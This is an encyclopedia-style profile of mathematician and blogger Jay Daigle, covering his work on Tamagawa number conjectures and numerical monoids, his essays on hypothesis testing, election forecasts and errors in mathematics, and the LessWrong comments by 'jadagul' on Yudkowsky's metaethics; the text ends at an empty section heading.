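# Jay Daigle (jadagul): mathematician, teacher and blogger

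## Mathematical training, research and teaching posts

Jay Daigle is a mathematician who teaches at George Washington University in Washington, D.C. Daigle writes essays for general readers at jaydaigle.net, including *Hypothesis Testing and its Discontents, Part 1* (2022), and has long taken part in the rationalist community. Daigle also blogs on Tumblr as jadagul, and an account on the forum LessWrong has the same name.

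The rationalist community is a loose online group that grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. Its members write about how to reason well, ethics and AI. Many favour Bayesian reasoning, which means treating beliefs as probabilities and revising them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The threads in *All of Jadagul's Comments + Replies* give a fair idea of the range of topics, which includes metaethics, free will, what a superintelligent machine might take "good" to mean, and a lot of Harry Potter. Many people read this community and argue with it without sharing all its views, and they are usually called "rationalist-adjacent".

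According to university records, Daigle earned a PhD in mathematics at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 2014, taught at Occidental College in Los Angeles, and then moved to George Washington University. Daigle's research is in two very different parts of mathematics, one that takes years of study just to understand the questions and another that anyone who can add can follow.

### Zeta values, one prime at a time

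The number theorist Matthias Flach supervised Daigle's doctoral thesis, *On the Local Tamagawa Number Conjecture for Tate Motives* (Daigle, 2014). The thesis belongs to a branch of number theory that connects infinite sums with facts about whole numbers. The best known of these sums is the Riemann zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which Euler rewrote as a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for every prime p. Mathematicians have since defined similar functions, called L-functions, for many other mathematical objects. Each factor depends on a single prime, but the values of the whole function contain information that no single prime provides.

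In a classical example, the series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … adds up to π/4. It is associated with the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. For number systems of this type, the class number formula gives the sum of the corresponding series as 2πh/(w√|D|). Here w is the number of roots of 1 in the system (here four: 1, −1, i and −i), D is a constant called the discriminant (here −4), and h is the class number, which equals 1 exactly when every number in the system factors into primes in only one way. So πh/4 = π/4, which means that h = 1 and factorization is unique.

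For the numbers a + b√−5, the matching series is 1 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/9 − 1/11 − 1/13 − 1/17 − 1/19 + …, and its sum is π/√5. With w = 2 and D = −20, the formula gives h = 2, so unique factorization fails. For example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

In 1990 Spencer Bloch and Kazuya Kato proposed a very general statement of this kind. Daigle calls it "a wonderful conjecture" and explains in the introduction how it contains both the class number formula and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Millennium Prize problem about rational points on elliptic curves. It is stated for motives. A motive is, roughly, the piece of an object's geometry that determines one L-function. For each prime p, Bloch and Kato define a group attached to the motive, and for almost every p the volume of that group matches the factor of the L-function at p. They multiply the groups together, divide out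 by a single group defined over the ordinary fractions, and call the volume of the result the Tamagawa number. They conjecture that this volume, an analytic quantity, equals the size of a certain finite group of symmetric elements divided by the size of a second group, which they also had to conjecture to be finite. Both sizes are whole numbers that one could in principle count.

Daigle's thesis deals with Tate motives, the simplest family of motives, whose L-values are the zeta values ζ(2), ζ(3) and so on. It works at one prime p at a time, so it uses the *p*-adic numbers, in which two numbers are close when a high power of p divides their difference. Let K be the *p*-adic numbers or a finite extension of them. Bloch and Kato found a space containing two lattices, or grids of points, that come from K. One comes from the integers of K through a map called the exponential. The other comes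 from Galois cohomology, which extracts information from the symmetries of field extensions. The local Tamagawa number conjecture specifies the relative volume of the two grids, up to factors that p does not divide.

When p = 5, K is the field of 5-adic numbers and the motive is the one associated with ζ(2), a theorem of Bloch and Kato gives the answer. The deciding term in their formula is 1 − 5⁻² = 24/25, the reciprocal of the factor of ζ(2) at 5. The 25 in the denominator means that the cohomological grid contains one in every 25 points of the other grid, so part of a zeta value appears as a comparison of the grids' sizes.

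L-functions have a symmetry, the functional equation, that relates their values at r to their values at 1 − r. The global conjecture, which is the main goal, should be compatible with this symmetry, and the local conjecture is equivalent to saying that it is. This is useful in practice, as Daigle and Flach (2015) point out in *On the Local Tamagawa Number Conjecture for Tate Motives over Tamely Ramified Fields*. For Dirichlet L-functions, which are a large class, the known proof of the global conjecture at integers r ≥ 2 starts from the result at 1 − r and uses the functional equation to transfer it to r. Daigle and Flach knew of no more direct proof.

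The difficulty of the local conjecture depends on K. An extension of the *p*-adic numbers is unramified if p stays prime in it, and ramified if p becomes the e-th power of a smaller element, apart from an invertible factor. The ramification is tame when p does not divide e. Bloch and Kato proved the unramified case for Tate motives, and other mathematicians later reproved it and added the cyclotomic fields, which are formed by adjoining roots of 1. In the thesis, Daigle gave a new proof for unramified fields, in a sharper "equivariant" form that includes the symmetries of K as well as the volumes, and began work on tamely ramified fields.

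Daigle's doctoral work gave a new proof of a known theorem, and was interesting for the tools it used. Every earlier proof had combined Iwasawa theory, which studies an infinite tower of fields at once, with a "reciprocity law", an explicit formula for the exponential map or its dual. Most such formulas hold only in restricted situations. Daigle used a law due to Frédéric Cherbonnier and Pierre Colmez that holds far more generally. If it could recover the known case, it might also work in cases where the older formulas did not apply.

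Daigle and Flach proved the equivariant conjecture for the motive belonging to ζ(2) when K is a Galois extension of the p-adic numbers of degree not divisible by p, with ramification degree e less than p/4. Previously, the only known tamely ramified cases were the cyclotomic ones, in which e divides p − 1. The smallest prime for which their theorem gives a new case is 17. For example, adjoining a cube root of 17 and the cube roots of 1 to the 17-adic numbers gives an extension with e = 3, which is less than 17/4 but does not divide 16, so only the new theorem covers it.

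The theorem covers only one zeta value, whereas the cyclotomic results cover all of them from ζ(2) up, and its bound e < p/4 excludes many fields. Daigle and Flach regarded it as a first result from a more general reformulation in the same paper, which they expected to use to prove many more cases in a later article. *Algebra & Number Theory* published the 55-page paper in 2016. Atsuta, Dainobu and Kataoka (2025) studied the same family of motives in *On the local equivariant Tamagawa number conjecture for Tate motives*.

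### Sums of 3s and 5s

Daigle's other line of research is older than the thesis. Scott Chapman, Daigle, Rolf Hoyer and Nathan Kaplan published "Delta sets of numerical monoids using nonminimal sets of generators" in *Communications in Algebra* in 2010. *Computation of Delta sets of numerical monoids* (2014) cites it.

A numerical monoid consists of 0 and every number that can be made by adding copies of a few chosen whole numbers, called its generators. The generators 3 and 5, for example, give 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 and so on. Generators play the role that primes play in multiplication, except that a number can have more than one factorization. With these generators, 18 can be written as 3 + 5 + 5 + 5, which has four terms, or as the sum of six 3s. The delta set of a number is the set of gaps between consecutive possible numbers of terms. For 18, the possible numbers of terms are 4 and 6,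 so the only gap is 2. The delta set of the monoid contains the gaps for all its members, as the introductory survey *Beyond Coins, Stamps, and Chicken McNuggets* (2019) explains.

With 3 and 5, the gap is always 2, because you can only get from one sum to another by swapping five 3s for three 5s or the reverse, and each swap changes the count by two. O'Neill and Pelayo (2015), in *Factorization invariants in numerical monoids*, give the general rule that when the generators are evenly spaced, the only gap is the step between them.

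Now allow 8 as well. Nothing new becomes reachable, since 8 is already 3 + 5, and that redundancy is what "nonminimal" means in the title of the 2010 paper. But there are new ways of writing the old numbers. Now 18 is also 8 + 5 + 5, so it can have 3, 4 or 6 terms, and the gaps are 1 and 2. Carry on to larger numbers and a pattern sets in:

| Number | Possible numbers of terms, using 3, 5 and 8 | Gaps |
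|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3, 4, 6 | 1, 2 |
| 19 | 3, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 20 | 4, 5, 6 | 1 |
| 21 | 3, 4, 5, 7 | 1, 2 |
| 22 | 4, 5, 6 | 1 |
| 23 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 |
| 24 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 1, 2 |

Multiples of 3 always have a gap of 2 between their longest and next longest sums, because the longest is all 3s and the next replaces five 3s with three 5s. All other numbers from 16 upwards have only gaps of 1, so the pattern repeats every three numbers forever. Chapman, Hoyer and Kaplan stated a general result of this kind in the title of another paper, "Delta sets of numerical monoids are eventually periodic".

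General theorems show that a delta set is always finite and that its smallest member divides all the others. But O'Neill and Pelayo note that few natural families of monoids have a known formula for their delta sets. They could not solve even a slight generalization of the evenly spaced case, and listed it as an open problem. One such generalization lets the first generator stand apart from an evenly spaced run, as in 5, 11, 12. *The Delta Set of a Numerical Monoid Generated by a Generalized Arithmetic Sequence* (2026) covers that family. Its author thanks Kaplan, Daigle's co-author from 2010, for help with some of the proofs.

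### Occidental College and George Washington University

Daigle spoke about these sums again a decade later, in an April 2021 talk called "Non-Unique Factorization in Numerical Monoids". It was one of two talks given before the George Washington chapter of Pi Mu Epsilon, an honor society for mathematics students, inducted new members. The topic suits students because they can test every claim with pencil and paper.

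In George Washington University's *2021 Mathematics Department Newsletter*, the chair, Frank Baginski, welcomed "Teaching Assistant Professor Jay Daigle from Occidental College" as one of two new faculty members. He did not mention what post Daigle had held at Occidental, or for how long. A teaching assistant professor is a faculty member whose job centres on teaching, not a graduate teaching assistant.

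In Daigle's first year there, all mathematics classes were online because of the pandemic. The department was also trying out group projects, undergraduate learning assistants, several routes to the same letter grade, and mastery grading, in which students earn marks by showing command of each topic, often over repeated attempts. Baginski credited these experiments to the faculty as a whole, so they are better evidence of how the department taught than of how Daigle did.

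Daigle's title is unchanged on George Washington University's profile page, *Jay Daigle*, which gives an office address but no course list, course notes or statement of teaching aims. The department's *2025 Mathematics Newsletter* (2025) has an item about an opinion piece on election predictions that "Professor Jay Daigle" wrote for the British broadcaster LBC. The *2026 Mathematics Newsletter* (2026) does not mention Daigle.

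University records include Daigle's titles, dates and theorems, but not the reasons for taking a teaching-focused job after a doctorate in one of the more technical areas of number theory, or for moving from Occidental to Washington.

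## Essays on statistics, science and mathematics

Daigle blogs at jaydaigle.net under the title Maybe-Mathematical Musings, subtitled "Math, Teaching, Literature, and Life". According to a 2024 author note, he studies mathematics teaching, modeling and metascience (research about how research works), and writes about how hidden assumptions shape decisions and beliefs.

The 2022 essay on hypothesis testing follows up an earlier post on the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings in fields like psychology and medicine do not reappear when someone repeats the study. Daigle thinks a major cause is that scientists use hypothesis testing to answer questions its inventors never meant it to answer. Part 1 covers the method's history, relying on a 2003 article by Hubbard and Bayarri that Daigle thinks more or less predicted the whole crisis. He planned a second part on how researchers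 use the method today and a third on alternatives, including Bayesian ones.

### Eighteen tanks of gas

In 2016 Daigle got a new car with a display that showed its gas mileage, and in 2019 a friend suggested checking the display's accuracy. For several months, he wrote down the displayed figure at every fill-up and calculated the actual mileage from the miles driven and the gallons used. Over 18 tanks, the display was too high 16 times, too low once and right once.

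To run a significance test, the method Ronald Fisher developed, you start by assuming that nothing is wrong. Here, this null hypothesis is that the display is as likely to read high as not, so each tank is like a coin flip. (Daigle counted the tie as "not high", which favors the car.) You then work out the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as yours. This probability is the p-value. It includes more extreme results because every exact sequence of 18 flips has the same probability, 1 in 2¹⁸, or 1 in 262,144, however ordinary it looks.

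There are 153 ways to get 16 heads in 18 flips, 18 ways to get 17, and one way to get 18. So

p = (153 + 18 + 1) / 262,144 ≈ 0.0007,

or about 1 in 1,500. Daigle gives 0.0006, or one in 1,700, which is the answer for exactly 16 heads. He seems to have dropped the other two cases from the sum after explaining why they belong in it. Nothing in the argument depends on this. A paired t-test, which uses the sizes of the errors as well as their direction, gave him a much smaller p-value of 0.00004.

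The calculation that gives 0.0007 assumes the display is unbiased, so the result can't be the chance that the display is accurate, though it is easy to read it that way. Daigle gives the example of a coin from the bank that comes up heads ten times in a row. The p-value is about 0.001, but you should still think the coin is normal, because nearly all coins are.

Suppose one coin in a million has two heads. If you flipped a million coins ten times each, the two-headed one would give ten heads, but so would about 977 ordinary coins, by luck. A coin that gives ten heads therefore has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the two-headed one. This is Bayesian reasoning, and it needs a number, one in a million, that doesn't come from the experiment. Fisher avoided such numbers on principle. He thought that probabilities only made sense for things you can repeat, and you can't rerun the world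 to see how often a hypothesis is true.

Daigle's reaction to the result was "huh, that's kinda funny", and he drew no firm conclusion. He had already half suspected the display, and he wasn't going to sue Honda over half a mile per gallon. If he had cared more, Fisher would have advised him to repeat the test, since Fisher regarded a fact as established only when a well-designed experiment rarely fails to give a significant result.

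### Weighing evidence and making decisions

Someone deciding whether to approve a drug can't repeat the trial forever. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson designed their method for this kind of decision, starting from the two ways to get it wrong. Approving a drug that doesn't work is a Type I error, and rejecting one that does is a Type II error. "Type I" means the mistake you most want to avoid. Daigle reports a consensus that approving an ineffective drug is worse, but adds in a footnote that he is not convinced.

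The chance of approving the drug if it is useless is α, and the chance of rejecting it if it works is β. Without better data you can only lower one by raising the other, so you decide beforehand how much you mind each mistake and set a threshold to match. After the experiment you follow the rule, whatever you believe about the drug. Neyman was explicit that "accepting" a hypothesis meant choosing an action and did not require anyone to believe the hypothesis.

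Fisher's test leaves room for "we don't know yet". *A Decision-Theoretic Formulation of Fisher’s Approach* draws the same line: a Fisher-style test is a screening procedure that ends either in a finding or in no firm conclusion, while Neyman and Pearson's has no non-committal option. The two methods come apart on quite ordinary results:

| p-value | Fisher | Neyman and Pearson, with α set at 5% |
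|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Strong evidence against the null hypothesis | Reject it |
| 0.048 | Much weaker evidence | Reject it, exactly as for 0.001 |
| 0.06 | Slightly weaker again | Do not reject it |

Neyman and Pearson's method guarantees only that if the null hypothesis is true and you stick to a threshold of 0.05, you will wrongly reject it 5% of the time. That is why it treats p-values of 0.001 and 0.048 alike, though doing so looks perverse. When the null hypothesis is true, every p-value is equally likely, so about five in 100 such experiments will come in under 0.05. One of those will probably be under 0.01, and it will be just as false as the others.

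If you would make an exception for a near miss and accept a p-value of 0.06, your α was really 6% all along, even in the experiments where you got 0.04 and the question never came up. Daigle compares this to a $20 spending limit that you ignore as soon as you see something you want for $25.

Daigle recommends Neyman and Pearson's approach when a doctor is choosing a treatment or a company is testing a new feature. He thinks Fisher's approach suits science better, where evidence builds up over many studies and nobody has to decide right away. He complains that modern researchers want both a measure of the evidence and a clear verdict, and have patched together a method that often gives them neither.

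### How big is the effect?

Daigle argues that scientists usually want to know how large an effect is, which neither method was made to tell them. Evidence can be overwhelming even when the effect is tiny. For example, he has plenty of evidence that he can move things by pushing them with a finger, but that won't help him knock over the Washington Monument.

A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, so you can't infer the size from it. Daigle's car example shows this, though he doesn't use it to make this point. The differences in his table average 0.7 miles per gallon, on a car that really gets about 32. If he kept recording for another ten years and the display stayed just as wrong, the p-value would fall almost to zero while the average stayed at about 0.7.

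He thinks this confusion caught out the psychologist Amy Cuddy, who studied "power poses", expansive postures that are supposed to make people feel more powerful. She began by asking whether the poses had any effect and ended up talking about how large it was, using a method that could only address the first question. Research on the minimum wage has a similar problem. Economists have produced duelling studies on whether raising it increases unemployment, and Daigle doesn't claim to know who is right. But he points out that if the increases so far had destroyed jobs on a large scale, the studies would have picked it up. So any effect is small, and he considers that a good enough answer to make policy with. (This only works if the studies were precise enough to notice a large effect, which you have to check for each of them.)

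Daigle exaggerates the difference between testing and measuring. You can test the hypothesis that the display overstates by 0.1 miles per gallon on average, then 0.2, and so on, and keep every value that the test does not reject. For his 18 tanks, at the 5% level, that leaves the values from about 0.4 to 1.0. This range is a 95% confidence interval, a standard way to report the size of an effect, and it follows directly from Neyman and Pearson's methods. The mistake is to look only at whether the interval includes zero. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane, Gal and colleagues, 2017) argues that confidence intervals, stricter thresholds and Bayesian substitutes all leave the problems of significance testing unresolved, and proposes giving up statistical significance altogether. Daigle takes a milder view and would keep the tests for the purposes they were designed for.

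His most serious example is the US Surgeon General's statement in February and March 2020 that masks "are NOT effective in preventing" Covid infections. That December, the World Health Organization said there was no evidence that vaccines would reduce transmission. In both cases, Daigle writes, there was real evidence, but not enough to meet the standard that medical authorities use for new treatments. A yes-or-no method turned "probably, but we aren't sure yet" into "no". He argues that saying "not enough evidence" would have been more honest and would have made the later reversal on masks less confusing. He also thinks the standard was too strict for masks, because asking people to wear them for a couple of months is much less risky than approving a cancer drug.

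I would guess most readers remember the other explanation, which is that officials were afraid of running out of masks for hospitals.

If that was the main reason, the wording had less to do with statistics than Daigle suggests. It would also change his weighing of harms and benefits, since recommending masks to everyone has a larger downside while nurses are short of them. Either way, he is right that "no evidence" and "not enough evidence" are different claims.

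### Believing an election forecast

Two years later Daigle defended acting on evidence that falls short of a test. The political scientist Justin Grimmer had argued in Politico that validating election forecasts by the usual standards of social science would take hundreds of years. Political Wire's *Don't Trust the Election Forecasts* (2024) quotes his complaint that there is "far less precision and far more punditry" in election forecasting than forecasters admit. In *Election predictions can’t be proven* (2024), an opinion piece for LBC, Daigle agreed that validation would take that long but said the problem was the standards.

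If someone correctly calls five coin flips in a row, which happens by luck about 3% of the time, you will probably start to believe they have a method. Presidential elections come once every four years, so the evidence builds up slowly. By Daigle's estimate, a forecaster who gets three out of four elections right would need nearly a century to pass a hypothesis test. With the conventional settings of 5% for α and 20% for β, the forecaster has to call at least 16 of 23 elections correctly, and 23 elections take 92 years.

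Daigle points out that people can't wait that long, and in most of life they don't. Investors who waited to learn which companies would succeed would be too late to invest. He borrows the forecaster Nate Silver's distinction between the Village (media and political elites, who move slowly and want certainty) and the River (gamblers, venture capitalists and tech founders, who are comfortable with risk). Daigle thinks Grimmer is asking for the Village's kind of certainty. People can also judge a forecaster like Silver on other evidence, including his record on Congressional races and the assumptions in his model, which anyone can criticize. Daigle concludes that you shouldn't "trust" the forecasts, in the sense of treating them as scientific fact, but you might want to believe them.

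This position is reasonable but slightly at odds with the 2022 essay, which treats Neyman and Pearson's test as a tool for making decisions on limited evidence and a poor guide to truth. The LBC piece treats hypothesis testing as the high standard for scientific truth, and says people make decisions without it. A short opinion piece has no room for two schools of statistics, but the earlier essay has a better answer to Grimmer, which is that the threshold should depend on how serious a mistake would be. Someone placing a small bet can therefore accept a much higher α than a scientist can.

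Another limit of the investor comparison is that it applies only to readers who have something to decide. Recht (2026), in *Off to the Races*, written a week before the midterm elections, doubts that most do. The Economist had just run 25,001 simulations of every House race and given the Democrats a 95% chance of winning the chamber. Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, asked why anyone needs to know an election result in advance, and the best answer he could find was entertainment. Daigle's argument still works for a campaign donor or a bond trader, but not for most people who check a forecast every morning.

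### Wrong proofs of true theorems

Daigle thinks that mathematicians rely on this sort of belief more than their papers suggest, even though mathematics is supposed to be the one field where you can prove things instead. In *Why Isn't There a Replication Crisis in Math?* (2022), he asks why mathematics has escaped the replication problems of psychology and medicine. *Errors in Publications* (2025), a blog post that misnames him "Joe Daigle", quotes the main steps of his argument.

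An obvious answer is that mathematicians replicate everything as they go. A psychology paper describes an experiment done elsewhere, but a mathematics paper contains the work itself, so anyone who reads the proof carefully has repeated it. When Tomte linked the essay on the forum Hacker News, one commenter found the question odd for this reason. The answer has some merit. Greiffenhagen, who interviewed 95 journal editors and collected more than 100 referee reports and letters, treats a referee's check of a proof as a form of replication.

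But Daigle doesn't think this answer is enough. Mathematicians know that published papers are full of errors, and people keep finding more when they translate accepted proofs into a form that a computer can check. As the subject gets harder, fewer people have the time and knowledge to check any given paper. He argues that mathematics is still sound because the major results usually survive: when someone finds a hole in the proof, someone repairs it. He attributes this to mathematicians' intuition about what is true, which he calls "mysteriously really good".

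Gwern Branwen lists Daigle's essay in the bibliography of *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, which reaches much the same conclusion from a large collection of anecdotes. The best of them is about David Hilbert. When German publishers wanted to print his collected papers, they found so many mistakes that they hired a young mathematician, Olga Taussky-Todd, to correct them. It took her three years. She managed to fix every paper without major changes to the theorems, except for one, a supposed proof of the continuum hypothesis. (No one could have fixed that one. Later work showed that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove the hypothesis.)

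Hilbert's intuition was not typical, and estimates of the error rate in ordinary papers are mostly guesses. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most of the new results were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Other mathematicians whom Gwern cites put the error rate at about 1% or at 1 in 333. These guesses differ by a factor of more than 100, so the true rate is unknown. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) has tried to replace the anecdotes with a large computational analysis of errors in papers on the preprint server arXiv. Testing Daigle's claim would also require finding out how many of the theorems held up despite the errors.

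One point in Daigle's favor is that most of the errors Gwern found were in proofs of true theorems, even though false theorems should be easier to catch. A single counterexample can expose a false theorem without anyone reading the proof, but to catch a bad proof of a true theorem, someone has to find the faulty step. In psychology, by contrast, Gwern notes that more rigorous follow-up studies typically find a much smaller effect, or one in the opposite direction.

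Still, intuition has sometimes failed badly. In the 18th century Giovanni Saccheri tried to prove that Euclid's geometry was the only possible one. He worked out many consequences of the alternative and found no contradiction, but rejected it anyway as "repugnant to the nature of straight lines". His results are now theorems of hyperbolic geometry. More recently, topologists studied manifolds, the higher-dimensional versions of curves and surfaces, and found an exotic type, those with Kervaire invariant one, in dimensions 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62. Many were confident that the pattern would continue, and they built many related conjectures on it. In 2009 Mike Hill, Michael Hopkins and Douglas Ravenel proved that there are none in dimension 254 or above. Victor Snaith had published a book on the subject weeks earlier, warning in the preface that it might turn out to be about things that don't exist.

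These are failures of the intuition that Daigle credits with keeping mathematics safe. They suggest that intuition is least reliable where mathematicians have few examples to learn from, but they are consistent with his claim, which is only that major results "generally" hold up.

Some mathematicians are more worried than Daigle is. Morris, in *Mathematicians hope digital "proof assistants" will fix the field's own replication crisis*, reports that Anthony Bordg of Cambridge has compared the state of published proofs to the replication crisis in science. Bordg and Daigle could both be right, because a literature can be full of true theorems that nobody has properly checked. A lack of checking is fine for a famous theorem, because the hundreds of people who use it would soon notice if it failed, but it is riskier for a minor result in a paper with few readers. Brent, in *Some Instructive Mathematical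 Errors*, describes one such mistake in a refereed journal, which he found only after at least one other author had relied on the false result and made further errors.

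## Comments on ethics and AI under the name jadagul

The LessWrong account that shares Daigle's Tumblr name is probably Daigle's. The name is unusual, and the account's owner is a mathematician. After asking why a certain space in physics had to be uncountably infinite, Jadagul joked that of course the mathematician would ask. Another comment mentions having been a graduate student at Churchill College, Cambridge, but George Washington University's profile of Daigle doesn't mention Cambridge. None of this is proof, so it is safer to credit the comments to Jadagul than to Daigle.

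Jadagul has written only comments on LessWrong, no posts. Many of them reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the site. The earliest answer essays that Yudkowsky first published on Overcoming Bias. Jadagul usually agreed with most of an essay but objected to how Yudkowsky used a word.

One of these words was "emergence". Yudkowsky had complained that people call things "emergent" as if that explained them. Jadagul thought the word was still useful, because we understand the world in layers. Everything is made of subatomic particles, but if you ask Yudkowsky why he wrote a post, he won't tell you how the quarks interacted. Another commenter replied by explaining how traffic jams form on a full but moving highway. One driver brakes a second or two longer than necessary, the driver behind brakes slightly longer still, and eventually everyone stops. The commenter thought this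 mechanism made "emergence" unnecessary. But you can accept the mechanism and still want a word for a jam that no driver intended, and the word only causes trouble when people use it in place of the mechanism.

### Would people agree if they knew more?

The longest argument was about ethics. Yudkowsky wanted to work out how to build friendly AI, the community's early term for a very capable AI whose goals are good for people, so he needed an account of what "good" means. In his view, when you call an action right, you are referring to the answer to an enormous calculation that weighs things like fairness, happiness and life. Nobody can write the calculation down, and people often get it wrong because they lack facts or reason badly. He hoped that people would agree if they knew more and thought more clearly, and that an AI could then aim for the answer they would share.

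Jadagul told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's moral philosophy was closer to his own than that of anyone else he had talked to, with the probable exception of the American philosopher Richard Rorty. Neither Jadagul nor Yudkowsky believes in a moral law that every intelligent being would have to accept. Jadagul could not think of an argument, even in theory, that would convince a sociopath not to kill people when he could get away with it. In *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov commits murder on the theory that great men are above ordinary morality. Jadagul saw nothing wrong with the theory: "He just didn't realize that he wasn't a Napoleon." Jadagul himself avoids hurting people because he feels empathy and because people tend to benefit those around them.

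They disagreed about how similar people are. Jadagul thought that Yudkowsky "grossly overestimate[d] the psychological unity of humankind", and suggested that he replace "right" with "E-right" (for Eliezer) in his writing. Jadagul's own standard would then be "J-right". The two standards might agree on almost everything, but something E-right would not necessarily be J-right.

Knowing more might not even settle disagreements about facts. Jadagul pointed out that some people act as if a core belief, such as the Bible being free of error, had a probability of exactly 1. In Bayesian reasoning, you update a belief H on evidence E with the formula

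P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

If P(H) is 1, then P(E) equals P(E | H), so P(H | E) is always 1 and no evidence can lower it. Yudkowsky could answer that somebody who reasoned better would never have been so certain. But then he is asking what people would think if they both knew more and reasoned differently.

### The order of the facts

Jadagul also saw a problem that could arise for a single person. Facts can change your values, and your new values then affect how you respond to the next fact, so the order in which you learn things could make a difference.

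For example, suppose you learn two facts about the founder of a charity:

- **A:** She saved thousands of lives.
- **B:** She raised the money by lying to donors.

If you hear A first, you may come to care mostly about results and then excuse the lies when you hear about them. If you hear B first, you may become stricter about honesty and then think the lives saved don't excuse the lies. Either way you know the same two facts, but you end up with different values.

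Jadagul used subscripts to label moral standards that change as someone learns new facts. Starting from right₁, learning the facts in set A would lead you to adopt right₂, while learning those in set B would lead you to adopt right₃, and each change is correct by the standard of right₁. Jadagul thought Yudkowsky would have no problem with this "as long as the diagram commutes", a mathematical phrase meaning that two routes lead to the same place. Here, right₂ updated on B must match right₃ updated on A. If it doesn't, "what you would want if you knew more" has at least two answers. Ten facts can be learned in 3,628,800 different orders, although many of them could lead to the same values.

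You could try to avoid the problem by imagining that you learn everything at once, or by averaging over all the orders you could learn it in. But people don't learn that way, so somebody would have to choose the procedure, and different procedures could favour different values.

After Yudkowsky replied, Jadagul mostly agreed with him, but suspected that each person's values would end up at their own "attractor", or at least at one that few others shared. An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. This objection is weaker than the one about order, because a person with only one attractor would end up with the same values whatever order they learned things in, leaving only the differences between people. Jadagul admitted to having no real evidence for the suspicion and no idea how to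 look for any.

### Two calculators

The argument resumed years later in a LessWrong thread about whether Yudkowsky is a meta-ethical relativist, someone who thinks that no single standard makes moral claims true or false for everyone. Yudkowsky says he isn't, but jadagul thought he was, and that he avoided the label only through his choice of definitions.

Jadagul compared "good" to the word "blonde", which Jadagul apparently uses differently from almost everyone else. Whether someone is blonde has a definite answer in Jadagul's sense and in the usual sense, but the two answers can differ. "Good" works the same way on Yudkowsky's account, with each speaker using the word in a slightly different language. Jadagul accepted that this makes moral claims objective within each language. But most listeners would understand the view more accurately if you told them that "good" has no objective definition.

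A commenter called endoself defended Yudkowsky with an analogy from his own essays. When a calculator works out 1234 × 5678, it is a fact about the calculator that it is working on that problem, but not that the answer is 7,006,652. In the same way, your brain determines which moral question you are asking, but not the answer. If you took a pill that made you enjoy cruelty, you would start asking a different question, and the answer to the old one would stay the same. So Yudkowsky does not hold the crude relativism in which cruelty becomes right as soon as you approve of it.

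The analogy leaves open whether two people are doing the same calculation, though. If my calculator is working out 1234 × 5678 and yours is working out 1234 × 5679, yours will show 7,007,886. Neither of us has made a mistake, so checking our work won't bring our answers closer together. Jadagul had this situation in mind with "E-right" and "J-right". Yudkowsky was not too worried about moral systems that differ only in the third decimal place. Jadagul agreed that such differences were probably unimportant for designing an AI, but still found them interesting.

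Another commenter tried to resolve this by reading Yudkowsky as describing a problem that people share. On this reading, when I tell you that you should do something, I mean that it solves a problem set by the mental machinery we both use to make such judgments. Our present opinions can differ to any degree because they are only attempts at the answer.

Jadagul doubted that many people have the same problem built in, and gave the "repugnant conclusion" as an example. If you judge a population by its total happiness, two trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, with a happiness of 1 each, make a better world than ten billion people with a happiness of 100 each, because the totals are 2 trillion and 1 trillion. According to Jadagul, the philosopher Peter Singer and the economist Robin Hanson rather like this result, while the philosopher Derek Parfit thought it nearly refuted the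 idea of adding up happiness. Jadagul expected Yudkowsky to agree with Parfit, and doubted that more information would make the two sides agree. In that case, Yudkowsky and Hanson can't really tell each other what they "should" do, because they have no shared problem for the word to refer to.

This is a good example because these people have thought about the question for much longer than most of us and still disagree. It isn't conclusive, since a few decades of philosophy still leaves people far from knowing everything. But a very powerful AI might have to decide how many people there should be, so it couldn't stick to questions everyone agrees on.

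The other commenter doubted that humanity would split over the repugnant conclusion, because people seemed similar enough. The commenter argued that people have the same brain regions, parents everywhere use baby talk, audiences on the other side of the world still watch *Macbeth*, and people mostly manage to live together peacefully.

Jadagul replied that moral disagreement doesn't have to lead to violence, and that people who disagree about one part of morality still have several hundred other parts on which they might agree. But some disagreements might remain however long people think about them. Jadagul thinks that getting angry is generally very wrong, while many friends think it is wrong *not* to get angry at something outrageous. As far as Jadagul could tell, neither side had a deeper reason that the other could argue with. Societies may even benefit from such differences, since it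 helps if some people, but not everyone, will accept harm to themselves to punish wrongdoers.

The commenter's best reply was that people call a value basic when they look for a reason behind it and can't find one, and that they are bad at seeing how their own minds work. Both sides of the argument about anger admire people who are tranquil and merciful as well as people who are brave and loyal. They might just weigh the same intuitions differently.

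This reply shows that Jadagul could be wrong about which values are basic, but not that people's values would converge. Two people who have the same intuitions but weigh them differently can disagree forever, unless some fact determines which weights are right. Jadagul accepted that people share a lot of mental circuitry, but wrote that "we can understand without agreeing, and be similar without being the same."

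Jadagul also doubted that errors of reasoning alone could explain the moral differences between people. Another commenter answered that you would expect such errors where group loyalties are involved, and that even experts can share an error for a long time. The mathematician John von Neumann published a faulty proof that quantum mechanics could not rest on hidden variables, and physicists trusted it for decades. Jadagul replied that the issue was what kind of differences people have, not how many.

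Neither Yudkowsky nor Jadagul had evidence about what people would value if they knew everything. Yudkowsky's definition of "right" depends on those values converging, so Jadagul only needed to show that they might not. If they don't, "right" in this sense refers either to nothing or only to the part of morality people share.

Jadagul thought people could change each other's basic values through literature and emotional appeals rather than arguments. This idea comes from Rorty, whose *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* Jadagul recommended in the thread. Stories can bring a society's morals closer together, but the result depends on what talented writers happen to believe. So even if everyone came to agree, they wouldn't necessarily have found the answer Yudkowsky was looking for.

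### Teaching a machine what "good" means

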